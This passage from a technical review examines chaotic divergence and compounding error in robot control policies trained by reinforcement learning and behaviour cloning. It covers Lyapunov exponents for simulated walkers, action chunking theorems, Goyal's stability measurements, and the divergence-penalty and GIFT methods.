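The exponents are $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 4$, about 0.69 and −1.39. Their sum is −0.69, so a small patch of starting states halves in area at each step. The system is a saddle, and it can't be chaotic because it is linear, although it counts as chaotic under the paper's rule. A run that starts at $x = 0.001$ passes one million after 30 steps and never comes back.

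Friction and impacts shrink volumes in state space for almost any walking robot, so the sum of the exponents should be negative whether or not the motion stays bounded. The rewards are better evidence that it does stay bounded. A Walker that scores 949 out of 1,000 must have kept its torso in roughly the right position for most of the run, and the floor and joint limits restrict the rest of its posture. It is therefore reasonable to call these walkers chaotic.

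### Measurements since 2024

For *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault trained new policies and estimated their exponents from the matrix of derivatives at each step, rather than by running displaced copies. This matrix describes how the step stretches and turns an infinitely small displacement, and they followed its effect along runs from 100 starting states per policy. With SAC, the largest exponent was positive on all six tasks, from 0.043 for a standing Walker to 0.206 for a running humanoid. The size of the displacements therefore did not cause the earlier result.

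They also tested Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), another common training algorithm. A standing Walker trained with PPO earned a reward of 959 and had an exponent of 0.0084, barely large enough to distinguish from zero in a 1,000-step run. Dreamer V3 earned almost the same reward on this task, but its exponent was twenty times as high. Even allowing for the different simulator, neither the Walker's body nor the task of standing seems to make chaos unavoidable.

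Chaos also seems avoidable in walking robots. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid learned to follow a periodic gait computed in advance. From a standing position, the robot's state approached the gait exponentially. The reward specified the motion to follow, whereas the standard Walker reward leaves much of it open.

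*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports exponents for an agent trained to navigate. After small disturbances, they clustered around −0.004, slightly convergent but close to neutral. The agent had no legs to control, so this result is weak evidence about walking. Neither study repeats the Walker measurements, and the evidence for chaos in trained walkers still comes largely from one team.

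### When divergence affects the reward

Two runs can differ in posture and still do the task equally well, so Young and Pugeault estimated a separate exponent for the reward. They treated the sequence of rewards as a one-dimensional trajectory. A negative exponent means that a small change in the starting state affects the reward less and less as the run goes on.

The current reward does not determine the next one, so reward is not a dynamical system in its own right. If the reward changes smoothly with the state, a growing difference between states will normally produce a difference in reward that grows at the same rate. This fails where the reward is almost flat, because quite different states then receive nearly the same reward. The reward exponent is therefore mainly useful for finding out whether the divergence affects the task.

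On the simple tasks, all three algorithms had negative reward exponents, including Dreamer V3, whose motion was chaotic. The pole's exact position in its small orbit was unpredictable but hardly affected the score. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, the reward exponents were positive.

Young and Pugeault then ran a SAC policy for Walker Walk from starting states displaced by varying amounts in one fixed direction. The policy did well on average, but some runs earned far less reward than others. They argue that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly nudging the robot towards its worst runs.

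An average score can hide occasional falls. Suppose that a policy scores 975 in 95 runs out of 100 and falls in the other five, scoring 200. Its mean is 936, which could also be the score of a slightly less skilful robot that never falls. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two starting states differ by the smallest amount a computer can represent, but one leads to the goal and the other to failure, so the average of the two returns matches neither outcome.

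The interquartile mean is even less sensitive to falls. In the example it is 975, because all five falls are in the discarded bottom quarter. Young and Pugeault summarise their 80 evaluation runs this way, so a policy could fall in nearly a quarter of its runs without lowering its reported score. The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing training algorithms when a few odd runs would distort the result. For safety, the worst run and the share of runs below some minimum would be more useful.

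### Sudden failures after a small change to the policy

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, kept the starting state fixed and changed the policy slightly instead. For a simulated robot called Ant, they took 600 policies from SAC, TD3 and PPO at various stages of training. They made 1,000 updated versions of each policy, each with a single ordinary training step, and ran each version for 1,000 simulation steps. They did the same for several other simulated robots. The physics and the policies contained no randomness, so any difference in return came from the update.

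An update counted as a failure if the return fell below half of its most common value. Many policies almost never failed, but others failed after up to about 10 per cent of updates. Policies with the same average return could have very different failure rates. In one pair of policies for a one-legged hopper, the more reliable policy hopped upright, and the less reliable one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster.

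Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing runs from the same original policy to see how the failures happened. In nearly every pair, both robots collected reward at almost the same rate until one suddenly made a misstep. The misstep ended the run for a two-legged walker, while a running robot got stuck in a state that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered. They describe such policies as "on the edge of failure".

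This is closer to an accident than a general loss of reward is, but it need not be chaos. A difference may have grown exponentially and stayed too small to notice until the last moment, or the robot may have been walking so close to the edge of its basin of attraction that a single small push could take it out. The rewards would look much the same in both cases. Measuring exponents could have helped to distinguish the two, but Rahn and colleagues did not do so.

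Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) independently found the same sensitivity in *Moments Matter*. They trained PPO policies on four simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The standard deviation of the return after a single update was 799 for the two-legged walker, compared with 106 for Ant.

It is less clear how to reduce the sensitivity. Rahn and colleagues proposed rejecting any update that makes the worst returns worse, which reduced the failure rate of their own policies within 40 updates. When Jabs and colleagues tried this method, it cut the spread for a walking robot from 799 to 643 but raised it for a running robot from 265 to 370. Their own method, which penalises extreme values in the predicted returns, cut the walking robot's spread to 196 but raised the running robot's to 413.

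*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies whose reward changes little when their weights change also keep their reward when something disturbs their actions. If so, sensitivity to training updates may matter even after deployment, when a robot's policy is usually fixed. A policy that often fails after one more update may also cope badly with a worn motor. Before deployment, engineers could test in simulation how often each policy fails after one more update, and use the results to choose the more reliable of two policies with equal scores.

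### From divergence to danger

In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, Young (2026) argues that chaotic behaviour can lead to unsafe outcomes and that high-performing policies remain unsuitable for real-world use without guaranteed predictability. The poor runs of the Walker and the falling humanoid in *GIFT* make this a reasonable concern. But the 2024 study measured only states and rewards, not falls, contact forces, injury or damage, and all its robots were simulated.

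Young and Pugeault also say that a chaotic system cannot correct itself after a single inaccurate observation. The exponents support only the narrower claim that the robot will not return to the trajectory it would otherwise have followed. It may still return to walking. After a person stumbles, their later footsteps never land exactly where they would have, but this is harmless unless the new path leads to a hazard, such as a hole in the floor.

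The exponent can be a misleading measure of safety. On the walking task in *GIFT*, the PPO humanoids had an exponent of 0.012 and the SAC humanoids had one of 0.19, so the PPO humanoids were much more stable by this measure. But they could not walk, and their reward was 28 out of 1,000, compared with 920 for the SAC humanoids.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, even treat divergence near obstacles as a good sign. They calculated exponents over short runs from every point of a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They argue that high values next to an obstacle mean the policy steers nearby paths away from it. In a world with a single wall, the average exponent along the wall rose from 0.004 before training to 0.099 after.

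Their own results give reason for doubt, because in a world with scattered blocks the average exponent beside the obstacles was 0.085 before training and 0.081 after. The measure therefore could not distinguish a trained agent from an untrained one. A high exponent shows that neighbouring paths diverge, but it does not show whether either path hits a block.

In another, more informative test, Nasir and Zenati ran many simulations from random starting positions and recorded where they ended up. With a ready-made TD3 policy for landing a simulated spacecraft, some runs reached the landing pad, but many more settled in two regions away from it. They tested only starts with no speed or tilt, a small part of what the lander might encounter. From many of these starts, the policy reliably converges to the wrong place. The record of end positions revealed this fault, which the policy's Lyapunov exponent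 would not have shown.

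## Error growth in simulated arms trained by imitation

Robot arms often learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to copy the recorded actions. The recordings cover only the states that the demonstrator visited, and training does little to determine what the network does in other states. A small mistake therefore takes the arm to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse. This is called compounding error. Like the divergence measured in trained walkers, it arises in the closed loop, so engineers may not see it when they test the network on recorded data.

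### How a perfect copy can be unstable

Let $x$ be an arm's deviation from its target and $u$ the action, with physics

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$$

When no action is applied, the arm's deviation halves at each step. The expert rests at $x = 0$ with $u = 0$, so every recorded state-action pair is the same. The policy $u = 2x$ fits these recordings perfectly and would also fit new demonstrations by the same expert. But although the arm and the expert are both stable, combining the arm with this policy gives the unstable closed loop $x_{t+1} = 2.5x_t$, in which a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after eight steps.

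Now suppose the policy plans an action chunk, a short sequence that it executes without new observations, and that only the first action carries the error and the rest are zero. The first step still multiplies the deviation by 2.5, but the physics halves it at each later step. A chunk of two actions multiplies the deviation by 1.25, so it still grows. A chunk of three multiplies it by 0.625, so it shrinks even though the policy is no more accurate than before.

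Chunking works only if the physics is stable. If a step with zero action multiplies the deviation by 1.2 instead of 0.5, the deviation at the end of a chunk is 3.2 times as large for a chunk of one, 3.84 times for two and 4.61 times for three. Longer chunks slow the growth per step because the bad action comes less often, but no chunk length can make the deviation shrink. Longer chunks can also spoil a good policy. With $u = -0.7x$, an arm that updates its action at every step halves its deviation each time, but if it takes the same first action followed by zeros, the deviation grows by about 4 per cent over a chunk of five.

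### What the demonstrations leave open

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that in some tasks a learner has no safe choice, unlike in the earlier example, where $u = 0$ fits the data as well as $u = 2x$. The expert in these tasks is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially, both under the physics alone and with the expert in control. Even so, the error during execution can exceed the achievable error on demonstrations by a factor proportional to $1.05^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, until the execution error reaches a ceiling. The value of $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

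The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that produce identical demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that matches the demonstrations destabilises at least one of the two systems, and the learner can't determine from the demonstrations which system it is controlling.

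Simchowitz and colleagues also give a simpler version with physics $x_{t+1} = \pm\rho x_t + u_t$, where $\rho$ is greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy $u = kx$ multiplies the deviation by $k + \rho$ or $k - \rho$, and one of these factors is always at least $\rho$ in size. A policy that alternates between $-\rho x$ and $\rho x$ avoids this growth because one of the two actions cancels the deviation whichever sign is correct.

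The $1.05^H$ result applies to smooth policies that respond only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It does not cover chunked policies, because most actions in a chunk respond to an older state. For physics that may be unstable, a stronger theorem gives error growth of $2^H$ for any policy and any algorithm that learns from the expert's demonstrations alone. Both theorems describe worst cases, so they do not show that ordinary tasks such as picking up a can are this hard.

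Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult stable systems. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error during execution rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects. Executing actions in chunks avoided exponential error growth.

### Chunks and noisy demonstrations as remedies

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunks prevent compounding error under certain conditions. Their main assumption concerns two runs of the physics with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$:

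$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

Here $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, and $C$ is at least 1. A difference in state or action may grow at first, by up to a factor of $C$, but its effect must then die away exponentially. The physics alone must satisfy this condition. The policy's response to the state must also have a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and the policy must be stable on some possibly inaccurate model of the physics that it uses, explicitly or implicitly, to plan its chunks.

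Under these assumptions, the real closed loop is stable if the chunk length $\ell$ satisfies

$$\ell > \frac{\ln\left(\text{a polynomial in } L \text{ and } C\right)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

The error during execution is then at most a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

The arm with $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$ shows that even a bad model can be good enough. Suppose the learner's model is $x_{t+1} = -1.5x_t + u_t$, which also fits the demonstrations. Under this model, $u = 2x$ halves the deviation at each step, so the planned actions are $2x$, $x$, $0.5x$ and so on. On the real arm, chunks of one to five actions multiply the deviation by 2.5, 2.25, 1.63, 1.06 and 0.66 respectively. A chunk of five is therefore long enough to shrink the deviation, even though the model has the wrong sign for the coefficient of $x_t$.

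To benefit from action chunking, a policy has to execute the chunk of actions it predicts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated arm task that requires precise insertion, using 100 demonstrations from a trained expert policy. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. They attribute the benefit to the arm's low-level controller, which tracks the positions that the policy commands and so makes the dynamics stable under those commands. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lacks this kind of stability, and chunking severely reduced its performance.

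For unstable physics, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them in some demonstrations, while recording the expert's intended actions. In the example, noise might push the arm to $x = 0.1$, where the expert still chooses $u = 0$. The copy $u = 2x$ predicts 0.2 there, so it no longer fits the data.

The theorem for noise assumes that the physics, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth, and that the expert's closed loop is stable. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and the noise has size $\sigma$, the execution error is at most proportional to

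$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the demonstrations}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The error can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the task, but not exponentially. Up to a limit set by the smoothness, more noise gives a better guarantee. The undisturbed demonstrations are needed too, because noise makes the robot drift away from the expert's normal path.

The noise doesn't need to target particular weaknesses, because the closed loop magnifies it most in the directions where errors grow fastest, and the demonstrations therefore spread out most in those directions. On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic when the noise was large.

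### Other explanations for the success of chunks

Chunks may also help for reasons unrelated to stability. People often pause during a demonstration, for example to check their grip on a drawer handle. The view hardly changes during the pause, so a policy given only the latest image can't determine when to start moving again. A chunk can contain the whole pause.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark, ordinary policies succeeded 69 per cent of the time, chunks 89 and delayed policies 94. On Tool Hang, the rates were 28, 75 and 52 per cent. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policies' rate on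 Tool Hang to 72 per cent, which suggests that chunks also benefit from combining several predictions.

Delay can help here, although it usually makes a feedback controller less stable. The older observation comes from a time when the arm had made fewer mistakes, so it is more like the training data. For physics in which differences do not grow on their own, Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunks and delays of $k$ steps both reduce the worst-case growth from $2^H$ to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. With $k = 10$, the growth factor falls from 2 to about 1.27 per step, which is a large improvement, but the bound still allows exponential growth for a fixed $k$.

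Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that long chunks mainly make up for a lack of memory. When they gave policies a long enough history of observations, those that took a new observation at every step performed best. Their results also conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding on Tool Hang, which they suggest may be due to the small number of demonstrations or to an expert that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time.

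A higher success rate with chunks is therefore weak evidence that chunks stabilise the loop. Disturbing an action and measuring how the error changes is more informative.

### Measuring how errors spread

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) did this for twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Four came from robomimic, a benchmark with human demonstrations, four from MimicGen, which generates new demonstrations by adapting human ones, and four from RoboCasa, which simulates kitchen tasks. For the robomimic tasks and two of the MimicGen tasks, Goyal used diffusion policies, which produce actions by starting with random numbers and gradually removing noise. The other two MimicGen tasks had demonstrations but no trained policy. For the kitchen tasks, Goyal used GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia.

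Each measurement began with a pair of runs from the same state. In one of them, Goyal added a random error to the first action, affecting only the commanded movement of the hand and not its rotation. The typical size of the error matched the policy's own prediction error on held-out demonstrations. The rest of the test took one of two forms:

- In the open-loop test, both runs replayed the same remaining actions, so the result depended on the physics and not on any correction by the policy.
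- In the closed-loop test, the policy planned again at every step in both runs. The two runs used the same random numbers, so that randomness in the policy could not separate them.

Goyal then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the runs:

$$\ln\|y_j - y'_j\| \approx \alpha + \lambda j$$

Here $y_j$ and $y'_j$ are measurements of the task in the two runs after $j$ steps, $\alpha$ reflects the initial size of the difference between them, and $\lambda$ is its growth rate per step. The main fitting window was 24 steps, and each state's rate was the average over eight disturbed runs.

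A state counted as stable or unstable only if it passed two tests. At the fitted rate, the difference had to at least halve or double over the window, which for 24 steps means a rate below −0.029 or above 0.029. The average rate also had to be at least 2.365 times its standard error, so that its sign was reasonably certain. All other states were unresolved.

The table gives open-loop results for states from the demonstrations. The final column covers the chunks that the trained policies planned themselves. The shares are percentages of the states tested.

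| Task | Median rate per step | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable | Unstable over 8 steps | Policy's own chunks: unstable over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (robomimic) | 0.015 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Can (robomimic) | 0.009 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 15.1 | 60.6 | 60.2 |
| Square (robomimic) | 0.017 | 1.5 | 70.6 | 27.9 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Tool Hang (robomimic) | 0.026 | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 65.6 | 70.1 |
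| Coffee (MimicGen) | 0.007 | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Nut assembly (MimicGen) | 0.009 | 4.7 | 75.2 | 20.2 | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| Square (MimicGen) | 0.020 | 1.6 | 68.6 | 29.8 | 63.7 | no policy |
| Stack (MimicGen) | 0.019 | 0.3 | 81.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | no policy |
| Open cabinet (RoboCasa) | 0.016 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 | 74.4 | 81.6 |
| Open drawer (RoboCasa) | 0.018 | 2.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 77.3 | 76.0 |
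| Counter to cabinet (RoboCasa) | 0.020 | 0.1 | 94.0 | 5.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| Turn on tap (RoboCasa) | 0.023 | 1.0 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 |

Over 24 steps, at most 5.5 per cent of states in any task were stable, and every task had more unstable states than stable ones. Most states were unresolved, usually because the error changed by less than a factor of two, rather than because its growth rate was uncertain. In 90 to 99 per cent of the states whose rate was large enough to count, depending on the task, the sign of the rate was also clear.

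The policies' chunks were about as unstable as the demonstrations, so the policies did not seem to limit chunks to states where the physics would damp errors. Over 8 steps, between 0.2 and 6.5 per cent of these chunks were stable.

Replanning at every step seldom made errors shrink. In the closed-loop test, each task had between 3 and 88 stable states and hundreds that were unresolved or unstable. Hardly any states that were unstable in the open-loop test became stable in the closed-loop test. They more often became unresolved or stayed unstable.

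Some states may have moved from unstable to unresolved because the measurement windows differed in length. The diffusion policies planned chunks of only 8 actions, so their open-loop rates were measured over 8 steps and the closed-loop rates over 24. The table shows that a longer window alone turns many unstable states into unresolved ones. The scarcity of stable states is a firmer result, because window length hardly affected their share in the open-loop tests.

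Goyal also trained a network to recognise unstable states in advance from camera images and the robot's joint sensors. Given one stable and one unstable state from demonstrations or policy runs, it ranked them correctly 63 to 94 per cent of the time in the open-loop test, depending on the task. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. Closed-loop behaviour was harder to predict because it also depends on how the policy reacts.

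### What the short-window rates can show

These rates measure short-run error growth, not long-run Lyapunov exponents. Goyal started with errors as large as the policy's own and followed them for at most 24 steps, without the repeated rescaling that Young and Pugeault used for the walkers. The errors typically grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. For example, 74.4 per cent of states in the cabinet task were unstable when measured over 8 steps, but only 3.2 per cent were over 24.

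A harmless process could produce the same pattern. If each action tells the hand how far to move from its current position, one command that is a centimetre too long leaves the hand a centimetre out of place for the rest of a replayed sequence. The gap opens over a few steps, because the arm needs time to move, and then stays the same. A line fitted to those first steps slopes upwards even though nothing is multiplying the error, and the fitted rate approaches zero over a long window. This may not explain all of the growth, particularly during contact, but a positive rate over 8 steps is therefore poor evidence of chaos.

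For the same reason, the 8-step results do not refute the theorem on chunks. Its assumption allows an error to grow by a factor of $C$ before it decays. The 24-step results are harder to reconcile with the theorem, because the assumed decay hardly ever appeared. The decay might have been too slow to detect, since Goyal would class a state as unresolved if errors shrank by less than about 3 per cent per step. But at that rate $1/\ln(1/\rho)$ is at least 35, and the theorem could require chunks of tens of steps, far longer than the eight actions the diffusion policies executed.

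How much an error matters depends on its size and when it occurs. At the median rate for Tool Hang, an error nearly doubles over 24 steps, which could make a precise insertion fail but may not matter when the arm moves through empty space. Goyal did not test whether the unstable states led to more failed tasks, collisions or damage, and all the tasks were simulated. Goyal also did not establish the best chunk length. Each test introduced a single error, whereas a working policy can make a new one every time it plans.

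### Perturbed demonstrations or a penalty

Goyal concludes that policies have to be deliberately trained to recover from errors, by exposing them to disturbed states and the corrective actions. This is reasonable because the diffusion policies in the study had no such training, but the study did not compare them with one that had it. The direct evidence that such training helps comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with simulated running robots and the Tool Hang task.

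The alternative is to keep the original demonstrations and change the training objective. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) derive conditions under which the gap between the robot's current state and the demonstrated states shrinks, and use them to shape the policy during behaviour cloning. Only some of the conditions need a model of the physics. The researchers tried the method on a robot arm that played air hockey. The aim resembles that of a divergence penalty in reinforcement learning, but here the robot should converge towards the demonstrations.

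The two approaches give the learner different information. With physics $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, a penalty on strong responses is enough, because it favours $u = 0$ over $u = 2x$. If the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the same penalty leads to a policy under which every deviation grows. A stable policy $u = kx$ then needs $k$ between −2.2 and −0.2, and neither the penalty nor the recordings at $x = 0$ contain that information. The learner could get it from a model of the physics or from a few demonstrations in which the expert corrects a disturbance.

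More generally, the $2^H$ theorem covers every learning algorithm, including those with a penalty, so a penalty cannot guarantee that a learner avoids compounding error without further information about the physics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with a known model can avoid compounding error by considering only policies that stabilise the real system, although the search may be slow.

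Penalties are more attractive when disturbing the robot could cause harm. Noisy demonstrations require someone to shake the robot while it works, which may be unacceptable when the arm is handling glass or working beside a person. Zhang and colleagues also caution that such noise may not suit highly dexterous tasks. A penalty can also be combined with chunks. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy is stable on its own model of the physics, and they suggest regularisation as one way to enforce this.

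## Training experiments that penalise diverging trajectories

Reinforcement learning has no demonstrations to disturb, so researchers who want stable behaviour usually change the training objective. In a 2024 paper, Young and Pugeault added a divergence penalty to Dreamer V3. Their later method, GIFT, retrains a finished policy to follow its own best run. In both cases they estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent in the simulator with and without the change.

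### A penalty on the spread of imagined futures

Dreamer V3's learned model of the task, known as a world model, has a hidden state, which summarises the past in 4,096 numbers, and a random part, which represents whatever the past leaves uncertain. Because of the random part, the model can start several times from the same moment and predict a different future each time. The 2024 paper uses the spread of these futures as an estimate of how fast nearby trajectories separate:

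1. Take the robot's current state and the model's hidden state, and draw three samples of the random part.
2. In each of the three futures, let the policy choose an action and let the model predict what follows.
3. Calculate the variance of the three predicted robot states and the variance of the three hidden states, and add both to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the futures are 15 steps long.

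If $S_t$ stands for the three predicted robot states at step $t$ and $H_t$ for the three hidden states, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{15}\left[\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + \mathrm{Var}(H_t)\right]$$

Training minimises the sum of this penalty and Dreamer V3's ordinary policy loss. The policy can therefore lower this sum by earning more reward or by choosing actions that keep the three futures close together.

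The penalty is much more sensitive to fast divergence than to slow divergence. At an exponent of 0.16 per step, a small spread grows elevenfold in 15 steps, and its variance grows about 120-fold. At 0.015, roughly the exponent for Cartpole Swingup, the spread grows by only 25 per cent. The penalty is also noisy because it estimates the variance from only three futures. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the typical error in that estimate is as large as the variance itself, so the penalty is informative only when averaged over many starting states. More futures would reduce the error, but Young and Pugeault used three to keep training time close to that of ordinary Dreamer V3.

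### Results on seven tasks

The table compares policies trained without the penalty (left of each arrow) and with it (right). The prediction horizon, calculated from the exponent, is the number of steps an error of 0.0001 takes to grow to 1.

| Task | Reward | Exponent per step | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 → 881 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → no limit |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 → 971 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
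| Cartpole Swingup | 781 → 866 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker Stand | 973 → 962 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker Walk | 949 → 951 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker Run | 646 → 698 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 → 675 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

Only Pointmass became convergent. The other six tasks kept a positive exponent, and on Cartpole Swingup the exponent rose by more than half. Each figure averages only three training runs, so a change as small as the one on Cartpole Balance could be due to chance.

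For a robot that acts fifty times a second, the forecast horizon on Walker Stand lengthens from 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. A forecast could then cover the full two seconds that a heavy machine might need to brake. On Walker Walk, the horizon lengthens by less than a fifth of a second, which would rarely change what a safeguard can do.

The six positive exponents also remain above 0.01. At a discount factor of 0.99, Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees a smooth return only for exponents below that threshold, so the guarantee does not apply, although the penalty made the walkers less chaotic.

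### Sensor noise

Young and Pugeault also tested whether the penalty helps a robot with poor sensors. They trained every policy without noise. Then, on every task except Pointmass, they added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to each observation. The penalised policies earned more reward than ordinary Dreamer V3 on Cartpole Balance, Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Walker Run, and about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run.

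These gains in reward under noise do not match the changes in exponent. Walker Stand had by far the largest fall in exponent among the six tasks, but no clear gain in reward. Cartpole Swingup's exponent rose, yet its reward still improved. Part of the improvement is unrelated to noise, since the penalised policies for Cartpole Swingup and Walker Run also earned more reward with perfect sensors.

The size of the noise makes the mismatch less surprising. An exponent describes only how tiny errors grow, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians in an angle is almost 29 degrees, and new noise is added at every step. A policy may handle such large errors well even though its tiny errors keep growing. On Walker Stand, the penalty kept noisy runs closer together in posture but hardly affected the reward for standing.

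### Spread that does not come from divergence

The variance of imagined futures mixes the divergence of the closed loop with the model's own uncertainty. Let the difference from a planned path be $x$, and suppose that the model predicts

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + \text{noise}$$

where the noise represents what the model has not learned. If $a$ is 0.5, the loop halves every error. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the variances over 15 steps add up to about 1.8. If $a$ is 1.17, errors grow as fast as in the trained Walker. But with an accurate model, whose noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the variances add up to about 0.11. The convergent loop therefore receives a penalty sixteen times as large as the divergent one.

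A policy can also reduce the penalty by keeping to states that the model predicts well. Young and Pugeault acknowledge something close to this when they describe the agent as optimising its confidence in future trajectories. That may be a sensible goal for a robot, but it differs from making errors shrink.

Randomness in the policy also adds to the spread, because the policy samples its actions separately in each future. Dreamer V3's ordinary loss includes a bonus for random actions to encourage exploration, and the penalty works against this bonus. Some of the reduction in variance could therefore come from less exploration.

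The model can also hide divergence. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer-type world models on four simulated tasks. It compared the body positions each model predicted over 50 steps from unfamiliar states with those the simulator produced for the same actions. The gap kept growing, but the disagreement between five separately trained predictors, a common measure of model uncertainty, soon fell to the level found in familiar states. The predictions tended to drift towards motions that were common in the models' training data, whatever the robot was doing. The models also predicted more reward than the robot earned.

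If all three of Dreamer's imagined futures drift into the same familiar gait, their variance is small even when three real runs would separate. Berger and colleagues measured disagreement between predictors, not the spread of samples from a single model, and predicted 50 steps ahead instead of 15, so their result applies to the penalty only by analogy. Young and Pugeault do warn that the penalty may be less effective when the model represents the dynamics poorly. A misleading model is one possible reason the penalty failed on Cartpole Swingup, one of the four tasks in *Biased Dreams*, but nobody has tested this explanation.

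The exponents were measured in the simulator, so the model's errors don't undermine them. The large improvement on Walker Stand is real, though it may have more than one cause.

### GIFT and the best recorded run

GIFT stands for Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning. It needs no world model and works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training has three stages:

1. Train a policy on the task in the ordinary way.
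2. Run the policy for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starting states, and keep the sequence of observations from the run with the highest total reward. This is the reference trajectory.
3. Continue training the same policy with a new reward for following the reference. The task's own reward no longer plays any part.

Let $T[l]$ be observation number $l$ in the reference and $o_t$ the robot's current observation. GIFT finds the reference observation closest to $o_t$ and sets the one after it as the target:

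$$\tau(o_t) = T\left[1 + \arg\min_l \|T[l] - o_t\|\right]$$

The reward depends on how close the robot's next observation comes to this target:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{\kappa^2\,\|o_{t+1} - \tau(o_t)\|^2 + 1}, \qquad \kappa^2 = \frac{17}{3}$$

Suppose there is only one sensor reading and the reference is 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5. A robot at 0.6 is closest to 0.5, so its target is 1.0. If it moves to 0.9, it gets a reward of 0.95, and if it stays at 0.6, it gets 0.52. The reward favours both staying near the reference and moving along it.

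The distance covers every sensor reading, including those not used in the task's reward, so a humanoid now loses reward if its arms stray from the reference.

### Results with SAC and PPO

The table gives exponents and horizons before and after GIFT, with the horizons calculated as before.

| Task | SAC exponent | SAC horizon | PPO exponent | PPO horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 → 0.0036 | 213 → 2,558 | 0.0084 → 0.0065 | 1,096 → 1,417 |
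| Walker Walk | 0.0661 → 0.0047 | 139 → 1,960 | 0.0455 → 0.0526 | 202 → 175 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 → 0.0106 | 110 → 869 | 0.1068 → 0.0635 | 86 → 145 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 → 0.0057 | 141 → 1,616 | 0.0116 → 0.0036 | 794 → 2,558 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 → 0.0034 | 48 → 2,709 | 0.0117 → 0.0048 | 787 → 1,919 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 → 0.0040 | 45 → 2,303 | 0.0096 → 0.0064 | 959 → 1,439 |

With SAC, the exponents fell by a factor of 8 to 56, and the humanoids that had been most chaotic improved the most. The horizon for a walking humanoid that acts fifty times a second rose from about one second to nearly a minute. Horizons of more than 1,000 steps extrapolate beyond the length of the reference run, so they are best read as meaning that errors hardly grew. At an exponent of 0.0034, an error of 0.0001 grows to only about 0.003 after 1,000 steps.

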